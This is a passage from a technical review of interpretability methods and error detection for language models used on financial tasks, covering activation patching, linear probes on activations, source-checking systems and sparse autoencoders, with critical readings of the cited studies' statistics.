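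The accuracy figures also need confirmation. A label counted as correct if it matched the direction of the share's three-day return relative to a benchmark. Llama 3's overall accuracy of 78.7% would be extraordinary for that task and is far above what the models achieved in the live test for Spain's regulator.

Attribution can help explain an error that someone has already found. Chen and Guo started with a label they knew was wrong. A general classifier had put Voleon, a hedge fund that uses AI, in the technology sector with a probability of 64% and in finance with 14%. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 50 percentage points to technology, while "quantitative investment management" added only 11 to finance. The researchers sensibly suggest more training on financial text.

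None of these studies measures how well attributions detect wrong sentiment labels before deployment. A firm could measure this with a few hundred headlines whose correct labels it knows. One group of reviewers would see each headline, the model's label and the attribution, and rate how suspicious the label looked. Another group would do the same without the attribution. If both groups' ratings detect wrong labels with the same AUROC, the attributions add nothing to what reviewers can learn from reading the headlines. The firm should also compare the ratings with the probability the model gives its label, which is easy to obtain.

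### Explanations that the model writes

Asking the model to explain itself takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values. AlMarri and colleagues tested whether the two methods agree. They had four open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences from tables. They then asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answer with the direction found by SHAP. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would give 33%.

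This is evidence against trusting such explanations, but the questions were about each feature in general, not a particular case. Some of the models also did barely better than chance. Llama 3.2 3B had an average AUROC of 0.526, so there may have been little consistent behaviour to explain.

Errors in a model's explanations might help identify its wrong answers. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, tested this idea at American Express on credit applicants, not financial news. Three small models classified 100 cases from a public German dataset, 50 positive and 50 negative, and explained each answer. Between 16% and 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, depending on the model and the type of case, and between 52% and 82% contained faulty logic, such as counting a bad attribute in an applicant's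 favour. The researchers report that both kinds of error were significantly related to wrong classifications, and propose using them to estimate confidence.

The published statistics don't support that conclusion for factual errors. The researchers used a chi-squared test on each group of 50 cases. When this test checks whether two yes-or-no properties are related, its statistic can't exceed the number of cases. Five of the six values for factual errors are above 50, and the highest is 96.24. The p-values instead fit a test of whether four combinations are equally common: right or wrong answers, each with or without an error in the explanation. That test can give a tiny p-value just because factual errors are rare.

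The value of 96.24, for Gemma 2 2B on negative cases, fits counts of 42, 8, 0 and 0. The model was therefore probably right on all 50 cases or wrong on all 50, so errors in its explanations could not have separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma and Phi-3.5 each had 51% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67, about what a model would get by labeling every applicant positive. The third model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right about half the time on positive cases whether or not its explanation contained a factual error. Its logical errors on those cases do seem related to its accuracy, but the published figures don't show whether it was more or less accurate when it made them.

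### The logit lens

A transformer normally converts only the last layer's vector into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vectors from earlier layers:

logits at layer ℓ = W × h(ℓ) + b

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at the final token position after layer ℓ, and W and b are the weights the model uses for its real output. The tester runs the model once, saves the vector after every layer, applies the formula to each and compares the logits of two answers, such as "positive" and "negative". If the model gives a wrong label, this may show whether the correct label was ahead in an earlier layer.

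Tatsat and Shater examined the next-word predictions at each layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, for the prompt "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely". In layers 0 to 4, "fall" scored higher than "rise". From layer 5, "rise" scored higher, and its lead was largest in layers 9 and 10. When "recession risk" replaced "good earnings", the predictions in the later layers shifted increasingly towards words such as "fall" and "decline".

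The researchers interpret this as the model refining its judgment. But training fitted W to the last layer's vectors, so applying it to early layers may give misleading logits. "Fall" may also have been the early layers' default for any sentence about share prices. Running the prompt without "good earnings" would help test this. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show which components caused the final answer, because the logit lens reads the model's vectors without changing them.

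### Activation patching

Activation patching tests causes by replacing an activation from one run with that from another. To find where a model processes the word "narrows", a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "Quarterly loss narrows", the clean text, and save its activations.
2. Run it on "Quarterly loss widens", the corrupted text, and record the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative".
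3. Run the corrupted text again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run and let the model continue from there.
4. Calculate how much of the clean result returns: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).
5. Repeat this for other layers, attention heads and token positions.

Suppose the logit difference is +2 on the clean text, −1 on the corrupted text and +0.5 after patching. The score is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so patching this activation restores half of the difference. The two texts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

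In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024) use "denoising" for putting clean activations into the corrupted run. This finds activations that are enough to restore the right answer. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, which finds the clean activations whose loss makes the model's answer worse. The two methods can give different results if the model has several ways to reach the same answer.

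Researchers have also used the method to trace how models do arithmetic, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), the results depend on the choice of texts, the output measure and the size of the replaced component. A high score is therefore evidence that a component contributes to the answer in that set-up, but it doesn't fully explain how the model works.

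### Attribution patching is an approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the two quantities as

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = gradient of M at a × δ

where M is the output measure, such as a difference between logits, a is the activation in the current run and δ is the change that would turn it into the activation from the other run. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. If a component matters only after its activation passes a threshold, the gradient before the threshold is near zero and the estimate misses it.

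Zhang and Wang compared the estimate with activation patching on 14 combinations of models and tasks. For the five most important components, the estimate's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate. A correction that accounts for curvature reduced the error for Llama 3.1 8B from 20% to 4% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% on a task about facts. A tester can use the estimate to choose promising components, then check them with activation patching.

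Finance papers sometimes confuse attribution patching with activation patching. Tatsat and Shater call their experiment "attribution patching", but they describe replacing activations from one run with those from another, which is activation patching.

### The finance experiments on GPT-2

Golgoon and colleagues at Discover Financial Services studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They first gave it eight customer complaints, such as one from a single mother refused a higher credit limit, and asked whether each described illegal discrimination in lending. The logit for "Yes" was on average 0.81 higher than the logit for "No", but because the correct answer was always "Yes", this doesn't show that the model could recognise discrimination. "Yes" also had a probability of only about 2% to 4%, with the rest going to "No" and other words.

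For activation patching, the researchers wrote four pairs of prompts. In the clean version, a man with a credit score of 600 qualifies for $80,000, and a woman with a score of 800 and the same income qualifies for $40,000. The corrupted version replaces the woman with a second man. The model has to answer whether this is a gender-based violation.

The model had only a tiny preference between "Yes" and "No". If these had been the only possible answers, "Yes" would have had a probability of 50% to 54% on the clean prompts and 45% to 48% on the corrupted ones. Patching showed that information about the second person's name began to move to the end of the prompt around layers 5 and 6.

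Tatsat and Shater used eight prompts about finance, such as whether a company's share price will increase when its revenue grows, or whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise. As they describe it, the corrupted version of the revenue prompt changes the answer at the end from "increase" to "decrease" but leaves "grows" unchanged, so it's unclear what financial information the patched heads carry. A clearer test would change "grows" to "shrinks" and measure the model's next word.

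The two studies highlight the following heads, where 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10. The first row shows each head's direct contribution to the logits, measured without patching.

| Experiment | Heads that helped most | Heads that worked against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Golgoon and colleagues, eight complaints, direct contribution | 6.3, 8.9, 11.4 | 0.6, 10.7, 11.0 |
| Golgoon and colleagues, four loan comparisons, patching | 10.2, 10.7, 11.3 (later layers) | 9.6, 10.6 (later layers) |
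| Tatsat and Shater, eight finance prompts, patching | 8.5, 10.5, 10.7 | 9.4, 9.6 |

Head 10.7 helped in both patching experiments but worked against the answer in the complaints experiment. Either its role depends on the prompt or the two methods measure different things. The overlap between the patching experiments may come from general behavior, such as copying earlier words, rather than anything specific to finance.

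Both studies are early demonstrations on an old and very small model. They show that a bank can run these methods on financial prompts, but neither tests whether the heads behave differently before the model gives a wrong answer, checks the heads on new prompts, or compares them with a simple signal such as the probability of the answer. A firm therefore can't use these lists of heads as an error detector, and it would have to repeat the search for any other model.

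*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) is more relevant to the problem with "smaller loss", although its sentences aren't about finance. Hatua patched activations between sentences such as "The movie was good" and "The movie was not good". Layers 0 to 3 responded most to whether single words were positive or negative, largely regardless of context. Simple negation and several other kinds of context had their strongest effects in layer 11, the last one.

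This suggests that a model could misread "smaller loss" if its early layers respond to the negative word "loss" and its later layers fail to adjust for "smaller". But Hatua measured sentiment with a classifier that reads the last layer, so patching that layer changes the classifier's input directly, and some of the late peak may come from the measurement. To test the explanation for FinBERT, a researcher would have to patch FinBERT itself, using pairs such as "loss narrows" and "loss widens", and compare the pairs it classifies correctly with those it misclassifies.

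## Detecting wrong figures with probes on activations

A linear probe is trained to predict whether a model's answer is wrong, using the model's activations on answers that have already been graded. It gives a score without explaining it, whereas activation patching shows which components affect an answer. In finance, researchers have mainly tried probes on questions with numerical answers, such as "By what percentage did the quarterly loss fall?", because a program can grade thousands of those answers.

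### Training a probe

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes on questions about real company filings. The procedure is:

1. Give the model an excerpt from a filing and a question, and let it reason step by step before it states a figure.
2. Grade the figure against the correct one.
3. Run the model over the question and its own answer, and save the residual stream at every token of the answer, two-thirds of the way through the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this is layer 21.
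4. Average these vectors, so that each answer becomes a single vector of about 4,000 numbers.
5. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the grade from the vector.
6. Test the regression on answers it hasn't seen, keeping all questions on one document in the same fold.

The formula is

h̄ = (1/|T|) × Σ hₜ

probability that the answer is right = σ(w · h̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

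Here T is the set of tokens the model generated, including its reasoning, hₜ is the residual-stream vector at token t, and the regression learns w and b. Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 4,000 and the answer had three tokens, with vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4). The average is (2, 2). If w is (0.5, −1) and b is 0.4, the sum is 1 − 2 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the probability that the answer is right is 35%.

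With about 4,000 weights and fewer than 5,000 training answers, the regression could easily fit coincidences. Regularisation limits this by penalising large weights. Cross-validation divides the data into five folds, and a probe trained on four of them scores the answers in the fifth. Questions on the same document are kept in the same fold, because otherwise the probe could learn to recognise the document. Wang found that splitting documents across folds inflates AUROC by up to 0.03.

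Wang's grader accepts figures within 2% of the correct one and allows for differences in scale, so 0.43 and 43% both count. It rejects any figure with the wrong sign. The 2% margin is too wide for some trades. If a company earns $1.01 a share and analysts expected $1.00, an answer of $0.99 passes, even though it turns a positive surprise into a negative one. A firm that trades on surprises would need to train its probe on stricter grades.

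### Wrong answers that survive eight repeats

Wang tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from two public datasets. FinQA supplied about 6,100 suitable questions, which financial analysts wrote about filings by S&P 500 companies. TAT-QA supplied another 1,138, which are shorter and more often ask for a figure that appears directly in a table.

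Each model gave one answer at temperature zero. Wang then drew eight more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.7, and called the first answer confident if all eight matched it. To save computing time, he did this for every wrong answer but only for a sample of the right ones, and weighted the results accordingly. On FinQA, the models differed greatly:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
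|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that were wrong | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Share of all answers that were confident | 82% | 36% | 72% |
| Share of confident answers that were wrong | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of wrong answers that were confident | 62% | 13% | 44% |

For Qwen3-8B, asking eight more times would therefore have given no warning of 62% of the errors. Some of these may be errors in the dataset. If FinQA lists a wrong figure and the model finds the right one, the model will probably give it every time, and the grader will record a confident error. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the grades are wrong.

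He compared the probe with four output-level signals. Three are based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For the fourth, the model sees its own answer in a new prompt and judges whether it is true or false. Wang also trained a classifier that combines all four. Among confident answers, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset and model | Wrong answers | Best single output-level signal | Four signals combined | Probe read before the answer | Probe on the answer |
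|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 9B | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output-level signal. The probe's lead was 0.13 to 0.15, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models. On TAT-QA, the lead was 0.06 to 0.12, but two of the three intervals include zero because there were so few confident errors.

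The probe helps less when the model's answers vary. For answers that changed on at least one repeat, its lead on FinQA shrank to between 0.05 and 0.06, and on TAT-QA the combined output-level signals did better than the probe. Agreement between the eight repeats is a strong signal for a model like Llama, which is rarely confident when it is wrong. Across all FinQA answers, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama, above the probe's 0.76, but 0.65 for Qwen3-8B, below the probe's 0.79. A firm should therefore measure how often its model is confidently wrong before building a probe.

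### Which errors the probe finds

Wang sorted the wrong FinQA answers by comparing the model's reasoning with the dataset's worked solutions. The examples below use the earlier headline about a loss that narrows to $40m from $70m. The AUROCs measure how well each method separates confident errors of one type from confident correct answers. The ranges cover the models with enough errors to test.

| Type of error | Example | Share of confident errors | Probe | Output-level signals combined |
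|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Divides by 40 instead of 70 and answers 75% | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | Uses the loss from a different year | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | Answers +43% instead of −43% | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale | Answers 4.3% instead of 43% | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| No figure given | Replies that the filing lacks the figure | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

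The probe's advantage is largest for computation and sign errors, where the output-level signals are close to useless. One likely reason is that once the model has written the wrong formula, every later token follows from it, so the model assigns those tokens high probability.

Work on simple addition suggests what a probe might detect in these cases. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and chose a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Probes on the activations just before the answer recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, so the information was often present even when the model got the sum wrong. The probes were probably not doing the addition themselves, because the two input numbers were already readable in layer 5, while the correct sum became readable only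 in much later layers.

Probes that predicted whether the model's first digit was right exceeded 90% accuracy. On word problems that need only addition, the probes' accuracy was between 80% and 90% in the later layers. Working with filings is harder still, because the model has to choose both the figures and the operation.

### How much of the score comes from the wording

A probe can score above 0.5 without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. Wang trained one on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which can't read or calculate, and it still reached 0.625. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the probe could learn, for example, that questions with certain words are more often answered wrongly. This control used a pilot of 800 questions that didn't focus on confident answers, so it is only a rough baseline for the main results.

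A second control, on the full FinQA data, supports the same conclusion. A probe on the model's first vectors, which represent each token without context, scored 0.67 to 0.70, about the same as the model's judgment of its own answers (0.66 to 0.70). The probe at two-thirds depth scored 0.76 to 0.79, so the model's processing added about 0.1 to the score from the words alone.

Wang's comparison therefore lacks an important rival, a classifier that reads the text of the question and answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, included one, although their tasks were about cybersecurity. Their baseline combined the text with token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and other output-level information. They then measured how much the AUROC rose when they added activations:

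- When the model had to recall the identifiers of security weaknesses, the gain was 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. There was little left to gain, because for Qwen the identifier it named was enough to reach 0.98.
- On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

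Wang's probe scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher than the combined output-level signals on confident FinQA answers. The gap might be considerably smaller against a baseline that also uses the text.

The probe that reads only the vector at the last token of the prompt raises a similar doubt. It reached 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers before the model had made any mistake, so it may be recognising difficult questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined this in a different kind of model, which runs the same layers several times. Once the baseline included question difficulty, activations early in the reasoning added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

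A system could use a warning about difficulty to send a hard question to a stronger model before the original model answers. But a firm might get much the same warning from a list of question types that its model often gets wrong. Probing the answer instead of the question raised the AUROC by 0.04 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma, and barely at all for Llama.

### A review queue for 1,000 answers

An AUROC of 0.77 doesn't tell a firm how many errors will get through. Suppose that Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA. About 301 answers will be wrong, and the firm has time to check 200. If reviewers recognise every wrong answer they see, Wang's results imply the following:

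| How the firm chooses 200 answers | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers left | Error rate among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 241 | 30% |
| Lowest self-assessment by the model | 111 | 190 | 24% |
| Four output-level signals combined | 114 | 187 | 23% |
| Probe read before the answer | 114 | 187 | 23% |
| Probe on the answer | 135 | 166 | 21% |

The probe finds about 24 more errors than the model's self-assessment, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 35. The probe also takes less compute. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication for each of its weights, whereas self-assessment requires the model to process the whole question and answer again.

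But 166 errors remain among the 800 unchecked answers, which is more than one in five. The model was confident in about 186 of the original errors, and the probe catches roughly 74 of those. Checking 300 answers instead of 200 would catch about 175 errors and leave 126 among the other 700, or 18%. That error rate is still too high for figures used in a trading strategy, so for this model the probe can reduce the reviewers' work but can't replace them.

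The benefit also depends on the model. When 200 of every 1,000 answers were reviewed, the probe caught 44% of Gemma's errors, compared with 38% for the combined output-level signals. For Llama, both caught 38%. Wang tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. Larger models that reason at length would probably make fewer errors, and it's unclear whether a probe would find the remaining ones.

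The probe works better when reviewers can check only a small share of the answers. When it ranked Qwen3-8B's confident answers from most to least suspicious, 79% of the top 5% were wrong. In the example, checking about 41 answers would find 32 errors that repetition would have missed.

Correcting the flagged answers automatically is harder than finding them. Sun and colleagues had the model redo the addition steps that their probe flagged. This fixed up to 11% of the wrong steps and didn't break any correct ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes four attempts to repair a model's reasoning by changing such error signals inside the model. All four failed, apparently because the signals accompanied the errors but didn't cause them.

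### Why a probe needs retraining for each task

When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output-level signals on the new dataset. Both datasets ask for figures from company reports, so a firm can't assume that a probe will work on its own documents just because the subject is similar. The firm has to grade several thousand of its model's answers to the kinds of questions it asks, and train the probe on those.

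The small size of TAT-QA may explain some of the weaker results there. There were 1,138 questions, so each probe had to learn about 4,000 weights from about 900 answers. Training on an equally small part of FinQA would show how much the amount of training data matters.

Poor transfer is common outside finance too. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six general datasets. A probe trained on one of these datasets, HaluBench, scored 0.80 on new HaluBench questions but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five.

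They also found that the design of some benchmarks inflates the scores. Four of the six datasets put a ready-made answer into the prompt instead of letting the model write its own. On one of these, a method that only compares the wording of right and wrong answers scored 0.98 without any access to the model. A probe's score on the same dataset fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself.

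Wang's models wrote their own answers, so his results don't have this flaw. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth are a warning for anyone working with filings, because RAGTruth tests whether a model's answer is faithful to the documents it was given. The two best probes, which reached 0.91 on HaluBench, scored 0.46 and 0.47 on RAGTruth, no better than chance. Most other methods did no better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

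Financial benchmarks can also contain shortcuts, such as answer length. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, examined PHANTOM, a dataset of 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers about American company filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Flagging every answer longer than 55 words would catch roughly 75% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag about 25% of the faithful ones. Any detector tested on PHANTOM should have to beat this rule.

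The researchers' own detector, a language model with a two-step prompt, raised accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6% on a new set of examples. But its instructions include the correct answer, which a firm wouldn't have in live use.

### The 98% result in "Liar Circuits"

*Dissecting the Ledger* (Mirajkar, 2025) looks for "Liar Circuits" behind arithmetic errors in GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Mirajkar used activation patching to find where the model processes a calculation. Layers 12 to 30 mattered at the positions of the input numbers, and layer 46 mattered most at the final token. This pattern is an average over five prompts, and the largest effect raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.73 percentage points.

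Setting layer 46's contribution to zero cut the probability of a wrong answer from 5.2% to 0.95%. Mirajkar takes this as proof that the layer is a bottleneck for the error. But removing a late layer can disrupt any answer, and the paper doesn't report how the probability of correct answers changed.

Mirajkar then trained a linear probe on layer 46 with made-up questions about revenue and costs. The probe was 98% accurate on made-up questions about opening and closing share prices. Mirajkar concludes that arithmetic hallucinations share a "universal" signature, which could allow one monitor to work on any financial topic.

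This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Swapping revenue and cost for opening and closing prices can leave the calculation unchanged. In a real filing, the model must pick the right row and year from a large table, and more than a quarter of the confident errors in Wang's test came from picking the wrong row or year. The model can't make that kind of error when a short question supplies the numbers. Accuracy also depends on how common errors are. If 98% of the test answers were wrong, a detector that always raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. Mirajkar doesn't report the share of wrong answers, the number of questions or the score of any simpler method. Wang's tests on real filings are much better evidence of how a probe transfers.

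### Recomputing the figure and checking the source

Wang compared probes with measures of confidence, but not with methods that check the answer itself. Such methods are the most obvious alternative for figures from filings. Unlike probes, they also work on models that can be used only through a vendor's interface.

The simplest check repeats the model's calculation in ordinary code. This catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong formula. In the headline example, (70 − 40)/40 is 75%, so the wrong answer would pass. To catch that error, the check must also test whether the model divided by the earlier figure, 70, as "fell by" requires.

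The system in *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and looks for the passage or table cell that supports each one. If a claim contains a computed figure, the system chooses one of 47 formula templates, fetches the inputs from the source and recomputes the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It would calculate the loss in the headline as 42.9% and reject the figure of 75%.

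On 1,200 answers that experts had checked claim by claim, the system detected hallucinations with an F1 score of 91.4%, compared with 72.8% for SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers. On computed figures, the scores were 90.2% and 71.3%. Wrong figures are harder to detect when they are close to the true ones. The system caught only 71.4% of those within 5%, so it could well miss the $0.99 in the earlier example. It also depends on finding the right evidence. The 24 analysts in a four-week trial reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, and 56% of these involved computed figures whose inputs were outside the text it had retrieved.

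A claim can match the source and still be the wrong answer to the question. For example, if someone asks about this year's loss and the answer gives last year's, it may pass a source check because the figure is in the filing. On FinQA, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported when it used the same retrieved documents as FinGround, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's. Yet their accuracy was similar, at 75.8% for GPT-4o and 75.1% for FinGround.

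Finding the right figures may matter more than doing the arithmetic in code. In *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, Agand (2026) had a model write Python code to calculate its answers to about 170 questions. With ordinary retrieval, this raised the share of correct answers only from 39.2% to 40.4%, or by about two questions. Adding a better retrieval system raised it to 49.1%. The paper is inconsistent about which Gemini model was the baseline, so the exact gains are uncertain.

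Agand, who works at a company that develops such tools, also trained a small language model to compare answers with their sources. It caught 83.6% of naturally occurring errors but rejected 18.5% of correct answers. If these rates held for the 1,000 answers in the review example, it would flag about 252 of the 301 wrong answers and 129 of the right ones, so reviewers would have to check about 381 answers. With the probe, they would check 300 and find 175 errors. The two methods were tested on different questions and on errors from different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

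None of these studies ran both methods on the same answers, which a fair comparison would require. Wang's probe had one of its largest advantages on computation errors, which are also the errors that recomputation with the right formula should catch most easily. A firm could start with recomputation and source checks, which also show the reviewer what is wrong, and then train a probe only on the answers that pass. If the probe still distinguishes the remaining errors from correct answers much better than chance, it detects errors that the other checks miss.

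### Sentiment labels and trading signals

No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict errors in financial sentiment labels or trading signals. Of the closest work, only *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) predicts a model's mistakes, but it does so for tool calls, the commands with which a model operates other software, and doesn't test trading. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) uses probes to find where Llama models represent sentiment, and Tatsat and Shater used a model's internal features to predict whether news would move a share price up or down.

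A firm could adapt Wang's procedure to sentiment labels. A label is often a single token, so the probe would naturally use the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. It would have to detect wrong labels better than the label's probability, which requires no extra computation, and better than a classifier given only the headline.

Probes are less promising for trading signals if "wrong" means that the price moved the other way, because the activations can't contain information that the model never received.

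The main obstacle to using probes on sentiment labels is the small number of errors. Qwen 2.5 made only about 180 errors on the unanimous PhraseBank sentences, and only some of those would be confident. Wang had at least 329 confident errors for each model on FinQA, while the 44 to 74 on TAT-QA were too few to be conclusive. If a classifier is confidently wrong on 4% of headlines, a firm would need about 8,000 labelled headlines to collect 329 such errors.

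## Reading and adjusting concepts with sparse autoencoders

A probe can flag an answer as probably wrong, but its thousands of weights don't show which concept caused the error. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the same activations as a long list of features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as inflation or takeovers. A tester can read the list to see what the model is representing. The tester can also steer the model, by raising or lowering a feature while it runs, to see whether the answer changes.

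### Many concepts in few numbers

In Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024, each residual-stream vector has 3,584 numbers. The model has to represent far more concepts than that, so it represents each one as a direction, which is a particular mix of the numbers. These directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because only a few concepts matter at any point in a text, but it makes a single number almost impossible to interpret.

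Tatsat and Shater give the standard formulas. The encoder turns a residual-stream vector x into a much longer list of feature activations h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = ReLU(W_enc × x + b)

x′ = W_dec × h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + α × Σ|hᵢ|

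The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and α sets the balance between them. The language model stays unchanged.

For example, a model with vectors of only two numbers might represent three concepts: "bad result" as (1, 0), "improvement" as (0, 1) and "takeover" as (−1, −1). The encoder could use x₁ for the first feature, x₂ for the second and −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ for the third, each followed by ReLU. With α at 0.1:

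| Concepts in the text | x | h | x′ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result (2), improvement (1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Takeover (1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Bad result (2), takeover (1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

The encoder recovers the concepts in the first two rows. In the last row, the two directions partly cancel, and the takeover disappears from the list. A tester who reads only the features would conclude that the text doesn't mention a takeover.

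Most of the studies below use Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Several use an autoencoder with 131,072 features for a layer of Gemma-2-9B. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which about 30 of these features are active at a time. Even for an open model, someone must train an autoencoder before these methods can be used.

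### How features get their names

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. The usual way to name a feature is to collect the passages that activate it most and have another language model describe what they share. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many of these names.

Tatsat and Shater also used Gemma-2B to describe its own features. They gave it the prompt 'The meaning of the word "X" is' and increased the activation of one feature at the position of X, so that the model described that feature. It described feature 471 as credit or financial risk, and feature 2691 as "to give, yield, or produce", typically in connection with information, knowledge or entertainment. The researchers list feature 2691 among the finance-related features, perhaps because "yield" also means the return on a bond.

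A feature's name can mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that was automatically named "names of researchers and scientific authors" but picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Another feature, accurately named "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French. A bank that monitors news in several languages could therefore miss most of what it is looking for even when the feature's name is accurate.

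Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, started from the names instead. They chose 46 economic topics, had a GPT model write short phrases about each, and recorded how strongly every feature of Gemma-2-9B responded. The score of a feature for a topic is

score = average activation on the topic × share of the feature's above-average activation that falls on the topic

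Suppose a feature's activation averages 2 across all topics, 6 on inflation and 4 on monetary policy, and is below average on the rest. It exceeds its overall average by 4 on inflation and by 2 on monetary policy, so the scores are 6 × 2/3 = 4 for inflation and 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3, for monetary policy. The researchers would assign the feature to inflation. They then dropped features that responded to too many topics or had low scores, which left 7,278 of the 131,072.

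The cut-off is generous, since a feature can respond to about ten topics and still pass. A feature for something outside the list still gets the nearest of the 46 names. To check the names, the researchers raised the top three features of each topic and asked the model for three economic concepts. Raising the derivatives features produced words such as "option" and "straddle", and features for nearly all the other topics also produced fitting words. This supports the names of at most 138 features and provides little evidence about the other 7,000.

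### The "brain scan" and the Treasury-bill error

With the features named, the researchers measured which topics influenced Gemma's economic forecasts. The model read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and answered whether each would increase or decrease 14 quantities, such as employment and the S&P 500. For each answer, they calculated

ℓ = log(probability of "increase" / probability of "decrease")

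contribution of a feature = Σ (activation at a token × change in ℓ per unit of activation)

If a feature has an activation of 5 at one token and each unit of activation raises ℓ by 0.02, the feature contributes 0.1 to ℓ, which raises the odds of "increase" by about 11%. Like attribution patching, this estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation changes.

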